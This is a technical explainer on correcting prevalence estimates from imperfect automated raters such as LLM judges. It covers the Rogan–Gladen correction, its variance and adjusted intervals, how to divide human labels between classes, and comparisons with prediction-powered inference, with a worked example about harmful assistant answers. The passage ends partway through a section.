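# Correcting Prevalence Estimates from Imperfect Automated Raters

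## What an imperfect rater's count measures

Automated raters are models or classifiers that label each of an AI system's outputs as having or lacking some property, such as being harmful, factually wrong or in breach of a policy. Most are now large language models, often called LLM judges. Developers use them to estimate prevalence, the share of a system's outputs that really have the property, because human reviewers can label only a few hundred outputs while a rater can label them all. But raters make mistakes, and their false positives and false negatives rarely cancel out. If a rater flags 6% of outputs, the true share may be 3% or 12%, depending on how the rater errs. A correction that epidemiologists developed for screening tests turns the rater's count into an estimate of the true share, if someone has measured how often the rater is wrong.

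Studies usually combine a small set of outputs labeled by humans with a much larger set labeled only by the automated rater. The small set alone gives an estimate with high variance, and the rater's labels alone give a biased one. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen et al., 2026) uses this arrangement, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) treats it as a classical measurement-error problem.

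### Terms and a running example

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its assistant's answers are harmful. The answers it cares about, such as all those the assistant gives to real users in a month, form the target distribution. An output is positive if it has the property of interest, here harmfulness, and negative otherwise. The true label is the one careful human review assigns. The prevalence, θ, is the share of the target distribution that is truly positive.

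The company draws 10,000 answers at random and runs the rater on all of them. The rater flags 620, so the raw rate p, the share of answers that the rater flags, is 6.2%.

Human reviewers have also labelled 600 outputs that the rater labelled too. Such a doubly labelled collection is a calibration set, and its four counts describe the rater's errors:

| True label | Rater flags | Rater does not flag | Total |
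|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Negative | 16 | 384 | 400 |

Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that the rater flags a truly positive output: 170/200, or 0.85. Specificity (Sp) is the probability that it leaves a truly negative output unflagged: 384/400, or 0.96. The false positive rate is 1 − Sp, here 0.04. (Machine learning texts often reserve "true positive" for a positive that the classifier has caught. Here it means any output whose true label is positive, caught or missed.)

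Youden's J combines the two figures as Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.81 in the example. A perfect rater has a J of 1. A rater that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a J of 0, and its output carries no information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) traces the index to Peirce in 1884 and Youden in 1950.

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are truly positive. Unlike sensitivity, it depends on the mix of material as well as on the rater. In the calibration set, precision is 170/186, or 91%, and it is that high largely because a third of the set is harmful.

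All of this treats the human label as the truth. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that reviewers either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed protocol. They note that if reviewers systematically disagree, the target may need to be redefined in terms of a distribution over human judgments.

### Two ways to get flagged

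An output can end up among the 620 by either of two routes. It may be harmful and the rater catches it. A share θ of outputs are harmful and the rater catches a fraction Se of those, so this route contributes θ·Se. Or the output may be harmless and the rater flags it by mistake, which contributes (1 − θ)(1 − Sp). Nothing else produces a flag, so

p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp).

Collecting the terms in θ gives an equivalent form that is easier to read:

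p = (1 − Sp) + J·θ.

The raw rate is therefore a straight line in the true prevalence. It starts at the false positive rate and climbs with slope J. With the example's rater, a system that never produced a harmful answer would still show a raw rate of 4%, and one that produced nothing else would show 85%. Of the 6.2% that the company observed, 4 points are the floor. The remaining 2.2 points, divided by the slope of 0.81, correspond to a prevalence of about 2.7%. (That division is the Rogan–Gladen correction. It assumes that the rater errs at the same rates on the target outputs as on the calibration set.)

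The rater's count is more than twice the true count, and labelling more outputs with the same rater would not help. A conventional 95% interval around the raw rate is narrow, from about 5.7% to 6.7%, and lies far above the true rate of 2.7%. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of a rater with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The rater labelled 1,000 outputs in each simulation, and they ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true rates. Conventional 95% intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of the 21 values.

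The slope matters when tracking a system over time. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that a rater shrinks every true difference in prevalence by the factor J. If harmful answers double from 2% to 4%, the raw rate in the example rises from 5.6% to 7.2%, an increase of less than a third.

### Which way the count errs

Subtracting θ from the raw rate leaves the false alarms minus the misses:

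p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) − θ(1 − Se).

When positives are rare there are many negatives to raise false alarms and few positives to miss, so the raw rate comes out too high. When positives are common the misses win and it comes out too low. The two kinds of error balance where

θ = (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp),

a crossing point that Lee and colleagues derive. For the example it is 0.04/0.19, or about 21%. Below that prevalence the rater overstates harm, and above it the rater understates it. At exactly 21% the raw rate happens to be right, although the rater is still mislabelling more than 6% of the outputs.

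The crossing point depends on the balance between the two error rates, which can differ greatly. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) examined how well language models validate feedback on 366 incorrect high-school programs. The validators recognised over 96% of valid outputs but under 25% of invalid ones. If an invalid output counts as the positive, specificity is above 0.96 and sensitivity is below 0.25. At exactly 0.96 and 0.25, the crossing point drops to about 5%, and a generator whose feedback was invalid 20% of the time would show a raw failure rate of about 8%. The running example has nearly the same specificity, but its raw rate errs in the opposite direction at that prevalence, so one error rate alone is not enough to tell which way a raw rate errs.

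### Rare failures, false flags and high agreement

Most failures that safety evaluators count are rare, and the rarer a failure is, the less likely a flagged output is to be a real one. The table shows how the example's rater, with the same error rates, would label 10,000 outputs at several levels of true prevalence. Agreement is the share of outputs on which the rater and human reviewers give the same label.

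| True prevalence | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | Raw rate | Precision | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85 | 396 | 4.8% | 18% | 95.9% |
| 2.7% | 231 | 389 | 6.2% | 37% | 95.7% |
| 5% | 425 | 380 | 8.1% | 53% | 95.5% |
| 10% | 850 | 360 | 12.1% | 70% | 94.9% |
| 40% | 3,400 | 240 | 36.4% | 93% | 91.6% |

The second row is the company's own case. Nearly two thirds of its 620 flags are false, although the rater's precision on the calibration set was 91%. The rater is no worse on the new material, but harmless answers outnumber harmful ones by about 36 to 1, so the 4% of harmless answers it flags outnumber the 85% of harmful answers it flags. With these error rates, false flags outnumber correct ones whenever prevalence is below about 4.5%.

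Agreement with the reviewers does not reveal this. It even rises slightly as precision collapses, because it mostly measures how often the rater leaves harmless outputs unflagged. A rater that never flagged anything would find no failures, yet in the first row it would agree with the reviewers on 99% of outputs, three points more than the real rater.

Collot and colleagues compare two judges on a proprietary set of 1,000 outputs, 83 of which were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations with a specificity of 0.85, and judge B caught 57% with a specificity of 0.92. B had the higher accuracy, or agreement with the reference labels (0.90 against 0.85), and the higher F1, a common summary of precision and sensitivity. A had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49), and the paper concludes that A is the better judge for comparing models because its counts preserve more of any real difference.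 That conclusion holds for comparisons, but a high J does little to ensure that a single uncorrected count is close to the truth. Judge A flagged 196 outputs and judge B flagged 116, so B's raw count was much closer to the true 83.

Evaluators nonetheless almost always report a language-model judge's agreement with human ratings and seldom the share of real defects it catches, according to Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) in *Catching One in Five*. They studied an agent that takes food and drink orders over several turns of conversation. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated gate failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. This is a small study by one company of its own product, and the gate missed defects partly because of how it was connected to the judge. In a later set of 220 conversations, the underlying judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate ignored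 the judge's scores and notes and failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded check. The case illustrates that sensitivity belongs to the whole procedure that produces the counted label, so a developer who counts the gate's verdicts needs to measure sensitivity on those verdicts, not on the judge's notes. A gate that passes everything has a J of 0, and prevalence cannot be recovered from its count.

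### Where the correction comes from

Public health researchers were using the share of people who tested positive to measure how common a disease was. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (*American Journal of Epidemiology*, 1978) showed that this share is "a bad estimate" and gave the correction. According to *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, Rogan and Gladen also argued that a procedure should be called a test only if it detects disease better than chance, meaning its J is above 0.

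Edwards and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, a raw rate of 5.3%. Correcting for the test's sensitivity of 0.94 and specificity of 0.97, both taken from a separate validation study, lowers the estimate to 2.4%. The corrected estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and its specificity came from only 32 uninfected people.

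Machine learning researchers knew the problem too, and Lee and colleagues cite Forman's 2005 work on counting positives with inaccurate classifiers. But Chen and colleagues found that recent uses of measurement-error models had been mainly medical, such as estimating the prevalence of COVID-19. They name the work of Lee and colleagues, first circulated in 2025, as a recent exception that brought the correction to language-model judges. Several statistical treatments followed within months, and applied work has begun to use the correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs drawn from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 human-labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. These error rates are close to those of the running example, and the study used them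 to correct its counts over 65,704 pairs.

### What "positive" means in a given paper

Papers differ in which class they call positive. Feng and colleagues count an incorrect response as positive, so θ is a failure rate, as in the running example. Lee and colleagues and Fiedler count a correct answer as positive, so θ is an accuracy. In a head-to-head comparison of two models, a positive may be a human preference for the first model's response, and θ is then that model's win rate.

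The identity holds under any of these conventions. Collot and colleagues note that relabelling the classes swaps sensitivity and specificity and leaves J unchanged, but precision becomes a different quantity, the share of unflagged outputs that are truly negative. Under Lee and colleagues' convention, the company's assistant has a raw accuracy of 93.8% and a true accuracy of about 97.3%, and its rater has a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.85. The crossing point moves from 21% to 79%, and the error that overstated harm now appears as an understatement of accuracy.

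Mixing the conventions can make the corrected prevalence badly wrong, and the error isn't always obvious. If the company corrected its raw failure rate of 6.2% with the two error rates swapped, it would get a prevalence of about −11%, and someone would notice. With a raw failure rate of 20%, the same mistake would give a plausible 6.2% instead of the correct 19.8%.

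## Computing the corrected estimate and its interval

The raw-rate identity gives the count that a known prevalence would produce. The company knows the count and wants the prevalence, so it has to solve the identity for prevalence. That takes one line of algebra, and most of the work is in estimating the uncertainty of the answer. The procedure assumes transfer, meaning that the rater's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the target outputs as on the calibration set.

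### Solving for the prevalence

Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides of p = (1 − Sp) + J·θ and dividing by J gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

For the company, this is (0.062 − 0.04)/0.81, the 2.7% already found. Out of 10,000 answers, the rater flags 620, but it would flag about 400 if all of them were harmless. Dividing the excess of 220 by 0.81 gives about 272 harmful answers. The calculation corrects the total without identifying which answers are harmful or changing any individual label.

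The formula divides by J, so it fails when J is 0. It still works when J is negative, as Edwards and colleagues point out, since a rater that does worse than chance also carries information. In practice, a negative J more likely means that someone swapped the labels.

### How much each measurement contributes

The 2.7% rests on three measured proportions, and sampling error in any of them carries over into the result. The delta method approximates the effect by multiplying the error in each input by a slope, which is how far the estimate moves when that input moves a little. The slopes are:

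- 1/J for the raw rate
- (1 − θ)/J for the specificity
- −θ/J for the sensitivity

An error in specificity matters in proportion to the share of outputs that are negative, and an error in sensitivity in proportion to the share that are positive. Each input is a proportion, so its variance is x(1 − x) divided by the number of outputs behind it. Multiplying each variance by its squared slope and adding the results gives

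Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m0 + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m1] / J².

Here n is the number of outputs rated, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of true negatives and true positives in the calibration set. Rogan and Gladen already gave this formula in 1978, according to Edwards and colleagues. The three terms in the bracket are very unequal in the running example:

| Source of error | Outputs behind it | Term in the bracket | Share of variance |
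|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 10,000 | 0.0000058 | 6% |
| Specificity | 400 | 0.0000909 | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 200 | 0.0000005 | 0.5% |

The terms sum to 0.0000971. Dividing by J² (0.656) and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. The plain 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.3% to 5.1%.

Specificity affects the estimate most because the estimate depends on the small difference between 6.2% and 4%, and the 4% comes from only 16 false flags among 400 negatives. One more false flag would lower the estimate from 2.7% to 2.4%, whereas one more correct flag among the 200 positives would lower it by less than 0.02 percentage points.

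Rating more outputs therefore hardly helps. If the company ran its rater on 100,000 answers instead of 10,000, the standard error would fall from 1.22 points to 1.18. Halving the original 1.22 points would take about 2,000 labelled negatives instead of 400. A developer who treated the two error rates as exact would drop the last two terms and report an interval of 2.1% to 3.3%, about a quarter as wide as it should be.

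The formula also assumes that both samples are simple random samples and do not overlap. In the East African HIV survey, 19 of the 244 pregnant participants declined the rapid test, and they differed from the others in age, education and other respects. Edwards and colleagues reweighted the tested participants to match the whole group. This changed the corrected prevalence only from 2.4% to 2.5%, but the standard variance formula no longer applied, so they had to use a more general one. The same problem arises when a company oversamples some kinds of traffic or takes several answers from each conversation.

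### The Lang–Reiczigel interval

The plain interval relies on a normal approximation that is poor when counts are small or proportions are close to 0 or 1. Lang and Reiczigel published an adjusted version in *Preventive Veterinary Medicine* in 2014. It adds a few imaginary observations to each sample before computing anything, which pulls extreme proportions slightly towards 0.5. Lee and colleagues use this version for language-model judges.

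For a 95% interval, z is 1.96, and the calculation on the company's counts goes as follows:

1. Add z²/2 flagged outputs and z²/2 unflagged ones to the target sample. The adjusted raw rate p′ is (620 + 1.92)/(10,000 + 3.84), or 0.0622.
2. Add one success and one failure to each row of the calibration table. The adjusted specificity Sp′ is 385/402, or 0.958, and the adjusted sensitivity Se′ is 171/202, or 0.847.
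3. Put these into the Rogan–Gladen formula to get θ′ = 2.47%, and into the variance formula, with the enlarged sample sizes, to get a standard error of 1.26 points.
4. Shift the centre by 2z²·[θ′·Se′(1 − Se′)/(m1 + 2) − (1 − θ′)·Sp′(1 − Sp′)/(m0 + 2)], which here is −0.06 points.
5. Go 1.96 standard errors either side of the shifted centre, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

The interval runs from −0.05% to 4.87%, which becomes 0% to 4.9% after raising the negative lower bound to zero and rounding. The reported point estimate stays at 2.7% because the adjusted figures are used only to build the interval. Lee and colleagues provide a short Python function that does all of this from the raw rate, the two error rates and the three sample sizes.

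The plain interval excludes zero and the adjusted one includes it. On these counts, then, the choice of method decides whether the flags alone are evidence of any harmful answers at all. (A reviewer who confirmed one harmful answer among the 620 would settle that question directly.)

The best evidence for preferring the adjusted interval comes from *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020), which simulated 1,000 data sets for each of 1,000 randomly drawn combinations of prevalence, error rates and sample sizes. Four older intervals contained the true prevalence much less often than the nominal 95%. Three of them treat the measured error rates as exact, and the fourth is the plain interval from Rogan and Gladen's variance. The Lang–Reiczigel interval's coverage was close to 95%, tending to be slightly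 higher. A limitation for safety work is that the study drew prevalence evenly between 0 and 100%, so only about one combination in twenty had a prevalence below 5%.

### Resampling and Bayesian intervals

A bootstrap gives an interval without using the slopes. It resamples the target outputs and the calibration outputs with replacement, recomputes the corrected estimate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Edwards and colleagues stress that both data sets need resampling, since resampling only the target would again treat the error rates as exact. For the running example, the bootstrap interval is roughly 0.2% to 5%, and about 2% of the resampled estimates fall below zero.

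The bootstrap can be unreliable when positives are rare. Cai, Ioannidis, Bendavid and Tian (2023, abstract reproduced by Stanford Health Care) warn that both large-sample approximations and the conventional bootstrap may be invalid for surveys from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when most positive tests could have been false. In the extreme case where the rater flagged none of the 400 negatives, every resample would also contain no false flags, so the bootstrap would estimate specificity at 100% with no uncertainty.

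Bristol Vaccine Centre's *single test*, a guide to software for correcting disease surveys, lists a Bayesian model alongside the Lang–Reiczigel method and resampling. The version that Flor and colleagues tested uses a uniform prior on prevalence and a distribution for each error rate based on its calibration counts. Its estimates always stay between 0 and 1. In their simulations, its intervals had about the right coverage and were slightly shorter than Lang and Reiczigel's. The model requires simulation software and a choice of priors, which affect the results more when there are few calibration data. Extended versions let the error rates vary between data sets.

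### Estimates below zero

The Rogan–Gladen formula gives a negative estimate when the raw rate is below the measured false positive rate, and an estimate above 1 when the raw rate exceeds the measured sensitivity. Neither is a possible prevalence, but ordinary sampling error can produce either one. In Flor and colleagues' simulations, where the error rates were valid by construction, about 4% of the estimates fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

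Suppose that next month the company's rater flags 350 of 10,000 answers. The estimate is (0.035 − 0.04)/0.81, or −0.6%. The usual practice is to report this as 0%, which is reasonable for a single figure but easy to misread as a finding that nothing harmful occurred. The adjusted interval runs from 0% to 1.5%, so more than one answer in a hundred could still be harmful. If the company averages its monthly estimates, it should use the untruncated ones, because raising only the negative estimates to zero would push the average up.

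How far the estimate falls below zero also matters. The −0.6% is about half a standard error below zero, so sampling error could explain it. A raw rate of 1% would give −3.7%, about three standard errors below zero, which sampling error alone would be unlikely to produce. In that case, the rater's false positive rate on the new answers is probably lower than the 4% measured on the calibration set. Flor and colleagues advise against correcting such estimates until someone has checked whether the error rates are relevant. They cite an Australian survey of *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, which reported only raw rates. Correcting them for the test's errors would have given two age groups a negative prevalence.

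### Weak raters need many more labels

The variance formula divides by J², so sampling error adds more variance when the rater separates the classes poorly. The division multiplies the variance by 1.5 for the company's rater, by 4 when J is 0.5, and by 100 when J is 0.1.

That understates the loss of precision, because the estimates of a weaker rater's error rates also have larger variances. If the company's rater had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.75 each, with the same sample sizes and true prevalence, the standard error would be 4.3 points instead of 1.2. From an estimate of 2.7% with that standard error, the company could conclude little more than that harm is not very common.

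Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* demonstrates the effect with three simulated classifiers, each applied to 50,000 records with a true prevalence of 30%. With a J of 0.8, the corrected estimates clustered around 30% even with few human labels. With a J of 0.1, they were widely scattered and converged slowly as the number of labels grew. The variance formula gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points for a J of 0.8 with 100 labels, and about 17 points for a J of 0.1 even with 1,000 labels.

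The job site also describes a real use of the method, to estimate what share of its poor job recommendations it could fix with information its system could already represent. A language model classified about 4,000 records. People checked about 100 of them and found that the model had a sensitivity of 73.5% and a specificity of 77.8%. The correction raised the estimate from 56.4% to 66.6%, with a 95% interval from 47.9% to 85.3%. The company treated this as support for going ahead and not as a precise threshold, and an interval 37 points wide justifies little more than that.

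Chen and colleagues tried the correction under harder conditions. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4's answers to those of three other models, using two language-model judges and only 40 to 50 human labels for each pair of models. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, so they excluded few possible win rates. Other ways of combining the same labels, such as prediction-powered inference, gave much narrower intervals.

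With very few labels the corrected estimate is also somewhat biased, because the measured J in its denominator is noisy. Chen and colleagues saw considerable bias in simulations with about 20 labels. Lee and colleagues derive a rough threshold for when correction reduces bias. If the labels are split evenly and sensitivity and specificity both equal q, the number of labels must exceed about 2q/(2q − 1)², which is 3 at q = 0.9, 30 at q = 0.6 and 110 at q = 0.55. Even above this threshold, the estimate may still be far too uncertain to use. In the running example the remaining bias is about 0.01 points, which is negligible.

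### Dividing the labels between positives and negatives

The company labelled 400 negatives and 200 positives, although nearly all of its uncertainty comes from the negatives. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels so that the interval is as short as possible:

m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1)·√[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)].

The first factor favours the class that is more common in the target, and the second favours the class on which the rater errs more. For the company the ratio is 15.1 × 0.52, or about 8 negatives for every positive. The rule assumes a nearly perfect rater, which lets it use the raw rate in place of the unknown prevalence. Minimising the variance formula directly gives a ratio of about 20 to 1, but the gain from going that far is tiny:

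| Division of 600 labels | Negatives | Positives | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 300 | 300 | 1.39 points |
| The company's split | 400 | 200 | 1.22 points |
| Lee and colleagues' rule | 532 | 68 | 1.07 points |
| Minimum of the variance formula | 571 | 29 | 1.05 points |

The rule uses error rates that nobody has measured yet, so the procedure starts with a pilot of, say, 10 outputs from each class. It adds one success and one failure to each pilot count, computes the ratio and divides the remaining labels between the classes accordingly. A pilot this small is crude but good enough. The most likely result for the company's rater is that it flags 9 of the 10 positives and none of the negatives, which would lead to labeling 549 negatives and 51 positives, with a standard error of 1.06 points.

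Finding outputs of a chosen class is harder, since nobody knows an output's true label before reviewing it. A developer can use material that people have already labelled or write harmful examples, but the rater may make different errors on that material than on real traffic. The rule also optimises for a single prevalence. If the company expects to reuse its calibration set when harmful answers are more common, 29 positives would be too few to estimate the sensitivity precisely.

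Evaluations with more than two labels, such as grades of severity, need enough examples of every grade. The correction uses a full table of how often the rater gives each label to outputs of each true grade. Lee and colleagues simulated a rater that sorted 1,000 papers into six grades and overused the middle ones. It put 312 papers in "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and a correction based on 200 labelled papers lowered the estimate to about 265. The correction also raised the estimate's standard error over ten repetitions from 2.4 to 11.8. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare grades before correcting.

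### How well the intervals perform

Lee and colleagues tested the adjusted interval in the same simulations in which intervals around the raw rate almost always missed. Each run also had 200 labelled outputs, split evenly between the classes. The adjusted interval's coverage stayed close to 95% at all 21 true accuracies because the interval is wide. At a true accuracy of 50%, the variance formula implies an interval about 21 points wide. Splitting the labels between the classes according to the rule above, instead of evenly, shortened the intervals. The results held for other error rates and for 500 labels.

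Another test used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. The task was to estimate the win rates of six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Each model's human-labelled comparisons were split at random 100 times, with 10% used to measure the judge's error rates and the other 90% used as the target. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits and averaged 18 to 27 percentage points long. Coverage above 95% may partly reflect the design, because the "true" win rate came from the same finite pool of votes as the samples.

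In both tests, the calibration and target outputs came from the same source, so the error rates matched by design. The results are good evidence that the interval accounts for sampling error, but they don't show whether error rates measured on one source apply to another.

### When correcting makes the estimate worse

Correction removes bias but adds variance, so it does not always reduce mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. For the company, it reduces the error substantially, because the raw rate is about 3.5 points too high and the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.2 points.

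If the true prevalence were 21%, the raw rate would happen to be unbiased, and correcting it would only raise the standard error from 0.4 to 1.3 points. With the company's samples, the raw rate would have a smaller mean squared error than the corrected estimate at any true prevalence between about 15% and 28%. The corrected estimate is still the better one to report, because the raw rate's narrow 95% interval has close to 95% coverage only when the true prevalence is near 21%. Towards either end of the 15% to 28% range, that interval would miss the true value most of the time.

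Lee and colleagues found the same tradeoff in real data when they ranked six Chatbot Arena models by estimated win rate. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the raw win rates reproduced the full human ranking in none of 100 splits, and the corrected ones reproduced it in 37. With GPT-4.1, a better judge, the raw win rates gave the right ranking in 86 splits. Correcting them reduced that to 46, because the noise in the measured error rates was larger than the bias the correction removed. When 40% of the data was used for calibration instead of 10%, the correction helped again, and the corrected win rates gave the right ranking in 75 splits, compared with 61 for the raw ones.

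Those losses came from noise alone, because the error rates applied to the target by construction. Error rates that do not apply to the target can do more harm, and collecting more labels of the same kind will not reduce that harm. Greiner and Gardner, writing in 2000 about diagnostic tests in animals, warned that adjusting for sensitivity and specificity can be very misleading if those figures are not valid for the study at hand. Flor and colleagues repeat the warning.

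## Choosing how to spend the human labels

The company could have reviewers label 600 answers drawn at random from the month's traffic, instead of using those labels to measure the rater's error rates. The share they found harmful would by itself be an unbiased estimate of prevalence. Several methods make this estimate more precise by adding the rater's labels on the rest of the traffic. For the same number of human labels, the best of them are more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, but they can be very inaccurate if the labelled answers come from a different distribution than the traffic being measured.

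### Four alternatives to the correction

Suppose reviewers label 600 random answers from the target distribution and find 18 harmful. The rater flags 42 of the same 600, including 15 of the 18 harmful answers. The share of the sample that reviewers label harmful, h, is 3.0%, and the share that the rater flags, r, is 7.0%. The raw rate over all 10,000 answers, p, is still 6.2%.

The human-only estimate is simply h, and it makes no use of the rater.

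Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the raw rate and adds the average difference between the human label and the rater's label:

θ = p + (h − r).

In this sample the rater's rate is 4 points above the reviewers' rate, so plain PPI takes 4 points off the 6.2%.

PPI++ is a later version that gives the rater's labels an adjustable weight, λ:

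θ = h + λ(p − r).

A λ of 0 gives the human-only estimate and a λ of 1 gives plain PPI. The difference p − r shows whether the labelled sample is typical of the traffic. Here the sample happens to contain too many flagged answers, which suggests that it also contains too many harmful ones, so PPI++ lowers the human-only figure a little. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even with a biased rater, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes. Chen and colleagues give the λ that minimises the variance,

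λ = [n/(n + m)] · θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)],

where m is the number of human labels and n the number of outputs that only the rater has labelled. For the company this is about 0.35.

Conditional calibration uses the labelled sample to estimate how likely an answer is to be harmful given the rater's verdict. That probability is 15/42 for a flagged answer and 3/558 for an unflagged one. The estimate weights the two probabilities by how common each verdict is in the target:

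θ = p·P(positive | flagged) + (1 − p)·P(positive | not flagged).

On this sample the methods give:

| Estimate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 18/600 | 3.0% |
| Plain PPI | 6.2% + (3.0% − 7.0%) | 2.2% |
| PPI++ | 3.0% + 0.35 × (6.2% − 7.0%) | 2.7% |
| Conditional calibration | 0.062 × 15/42 + 0.938 × 3/558 | 2.7% |
| Rogan–Gladen | (0.062 − 27/582) / (15/18 − 27/582) | 2.0% |

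PPI++ and conditional calibration agree because, when the rater gives only yes-or-no verdicts, conditional calibration is the same as PPI++ with λ set to the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.357 − 0.005, or about 0.35.

According to *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025), plain PPI is an older method that survey statisticians call the difference estimator, and PPI++ is their generalised regression estimator, which dates from the 1970s.

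### What has to match between the labelled outputs and the target

Each method assumes that some quantity measured on the labelled outputs is the same in the target, and the estimate is biased if it differs. The table below follows Lee and colleagues' comparison of these assumptions and adds PPI++. Its last column shows the result the company would get from each method using its existing calibration set, in which a third of the outputs are harmful.

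| Estimate | What must be the same in the labelled outputs and the target | Result from the existing calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | Prevalence | 33.3% |
| Plain PPI | Average difference between human and rater labels | 8.5% |
| PPI++ | Prevalence minus λ times the raw rate | 13.6% |
| Conditional calibration | Share of positives among flagged outputs and among unflagged outputs | 12.5% |
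| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 2.7% |

In this example, the calibration set and the company's traffic differ only in how common harmful answers are. This is called label shift, where prevalence changes but the distribution of the rater's outputs within each true class stays the same. Label shift changes everything in the middle column except sensitivity and specificity. For instance, precision is 91% in the calibration set but only 37% in the company's traffic, so conditional calibration counts far too many of the 620 flags as real.

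Lee and colleagues confirmed this with the same simulated rater as in their coverage tests (sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, counting a correct answer as a positive). The true accuracy in the target was 50%, and the accuracy in the 200-item calibration set varied from 25% to 75%. Over 10,000 runs at each setting, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. According to their formulas, when the calibration accuracy is 25%, the human-only estimate is 25 points too low, conditional calibration is 18 points too low and plain PPI is 10 points too low.

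Label shift is common because calibration sets are expensive. Developers tend to build one in advance, with enough examples of each class to study the rater's mistakes, and reuse it on new batches of outputs whose prevalence is unknown. If the labelled outputs are instead a random sample of the target, every condition in the table holds and the choice between methods depends only on precision.

### What 600 labels buy

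With a random sample of m target outputs, the variance of the human-only estimate is θ(1 − θ)/m. Chen and colleagues give the variance of plain PPI, which is

p(1 − p)/n + [d − (θ − p)²]/m,

where d is the share of outputs on which the rater and the reviewers disagree. With the best λ, the variance of PPI++ simplifies to

[θ(1 − θ)/m] · [1 − ρ²·n/(n + m)],

where ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the rater's labels. The first factor is the human-only variance, so the second is the fraction that remains after adding the rater.

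The table shows the results of these formulas and the Rogan–Gladen variance formula for 600 human labels and 10,000 rater labels. The right-hand column shows the results for the same rater if 30% of answers were harmful.

| Use of the 600 labels | Standard error at 2.7% prevalence | Standard error at 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, existing calibration set | 1.22 points | 1.38 points |
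| Rogan–Gladen, random target outputs | 1.06 points | 1.40 points |
| Plain PPI | 0.87 points | 1.19 points |
| Human-only | 0.66 points | 1.87 points |
| PPI++ | 0.56 points | 1.12 points |

At the company's actual prevalence, correcting the rater's count is the least precise option. The human-only estimate would have a 95% interval from about 1.4% to 4.0%, compared with 0.3% to 5.1% for the correction. The reviewers could match the correction's precision by labelling only about 180 random answers, without running the rater.

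The correction is less accurate than the human-only estimate when harmful answers are rare. Reviewers who label random answers see harm in about 3% of them, so the count varies little from sample to sample. The correction's error comes mostly from error in the measured specificity, which does not shrink when prevalence falls. When 30% of answers are harmful, the human-only estimate is much noisier, and the correction is more accurate.

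When 2.7% of answers are harmful, plain PPI is also less precise than the human-only estimate, because it gives the rater's labels full weight. The rater disagrees with the reviewers on 4.3% of answers, more than the share that are harmful, so the differences that plain PPI averages vary more than the human labels do. The variance is a parabola in λ, the weight on the rater's labels. Plain PPI (λ = 1) has a lower variance than the human-only estimate (λ = 0) only if the parabola's minimum is above λ = 0.5, and the company's is at 0.35.

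PPI++ performs best in both columns, but its advantage shrinks as harmful answers become rarer. Its 600 human labels are equivalent to about 1,670 labels used alone at 30% prevalence, and about 835 at 2.7%. If only 0.1% of answers were harmful, they would be equivalent to about 610, because almost every flag would be false and the flags would provide very little information about how many harmful answers the sample had missed. At that prevalence, a sample of 600 would contain no harmful answers more than half the time. For failures that rare, simple random labelling is a poor design with or without the rater, and sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately is usually better.

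### When the correction beats labelling the target

Lee and colleagues derived a general condition for when the correction is the better use of a fixed number of labels. Their Proposition 6.1 compares two plans. In the first, reviewers label m random target outputs and report the share that are positive. In the second, reviewers use the m labels to measure the rater's sensitivity and specificity, and the rater then labels an unlimited number of target outputs. Unlimited rating removes the sampling error in the raw rate, which slightly favours the correction. The human-labelled outputs contain positives and negatives in their natural proportions.

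When m is large, the correction has the smaller variance if

θ(1 − θ) ≥ [(1 − θ)·Sp(1 − Sp) + θ·Se(1 − Se)] / J².

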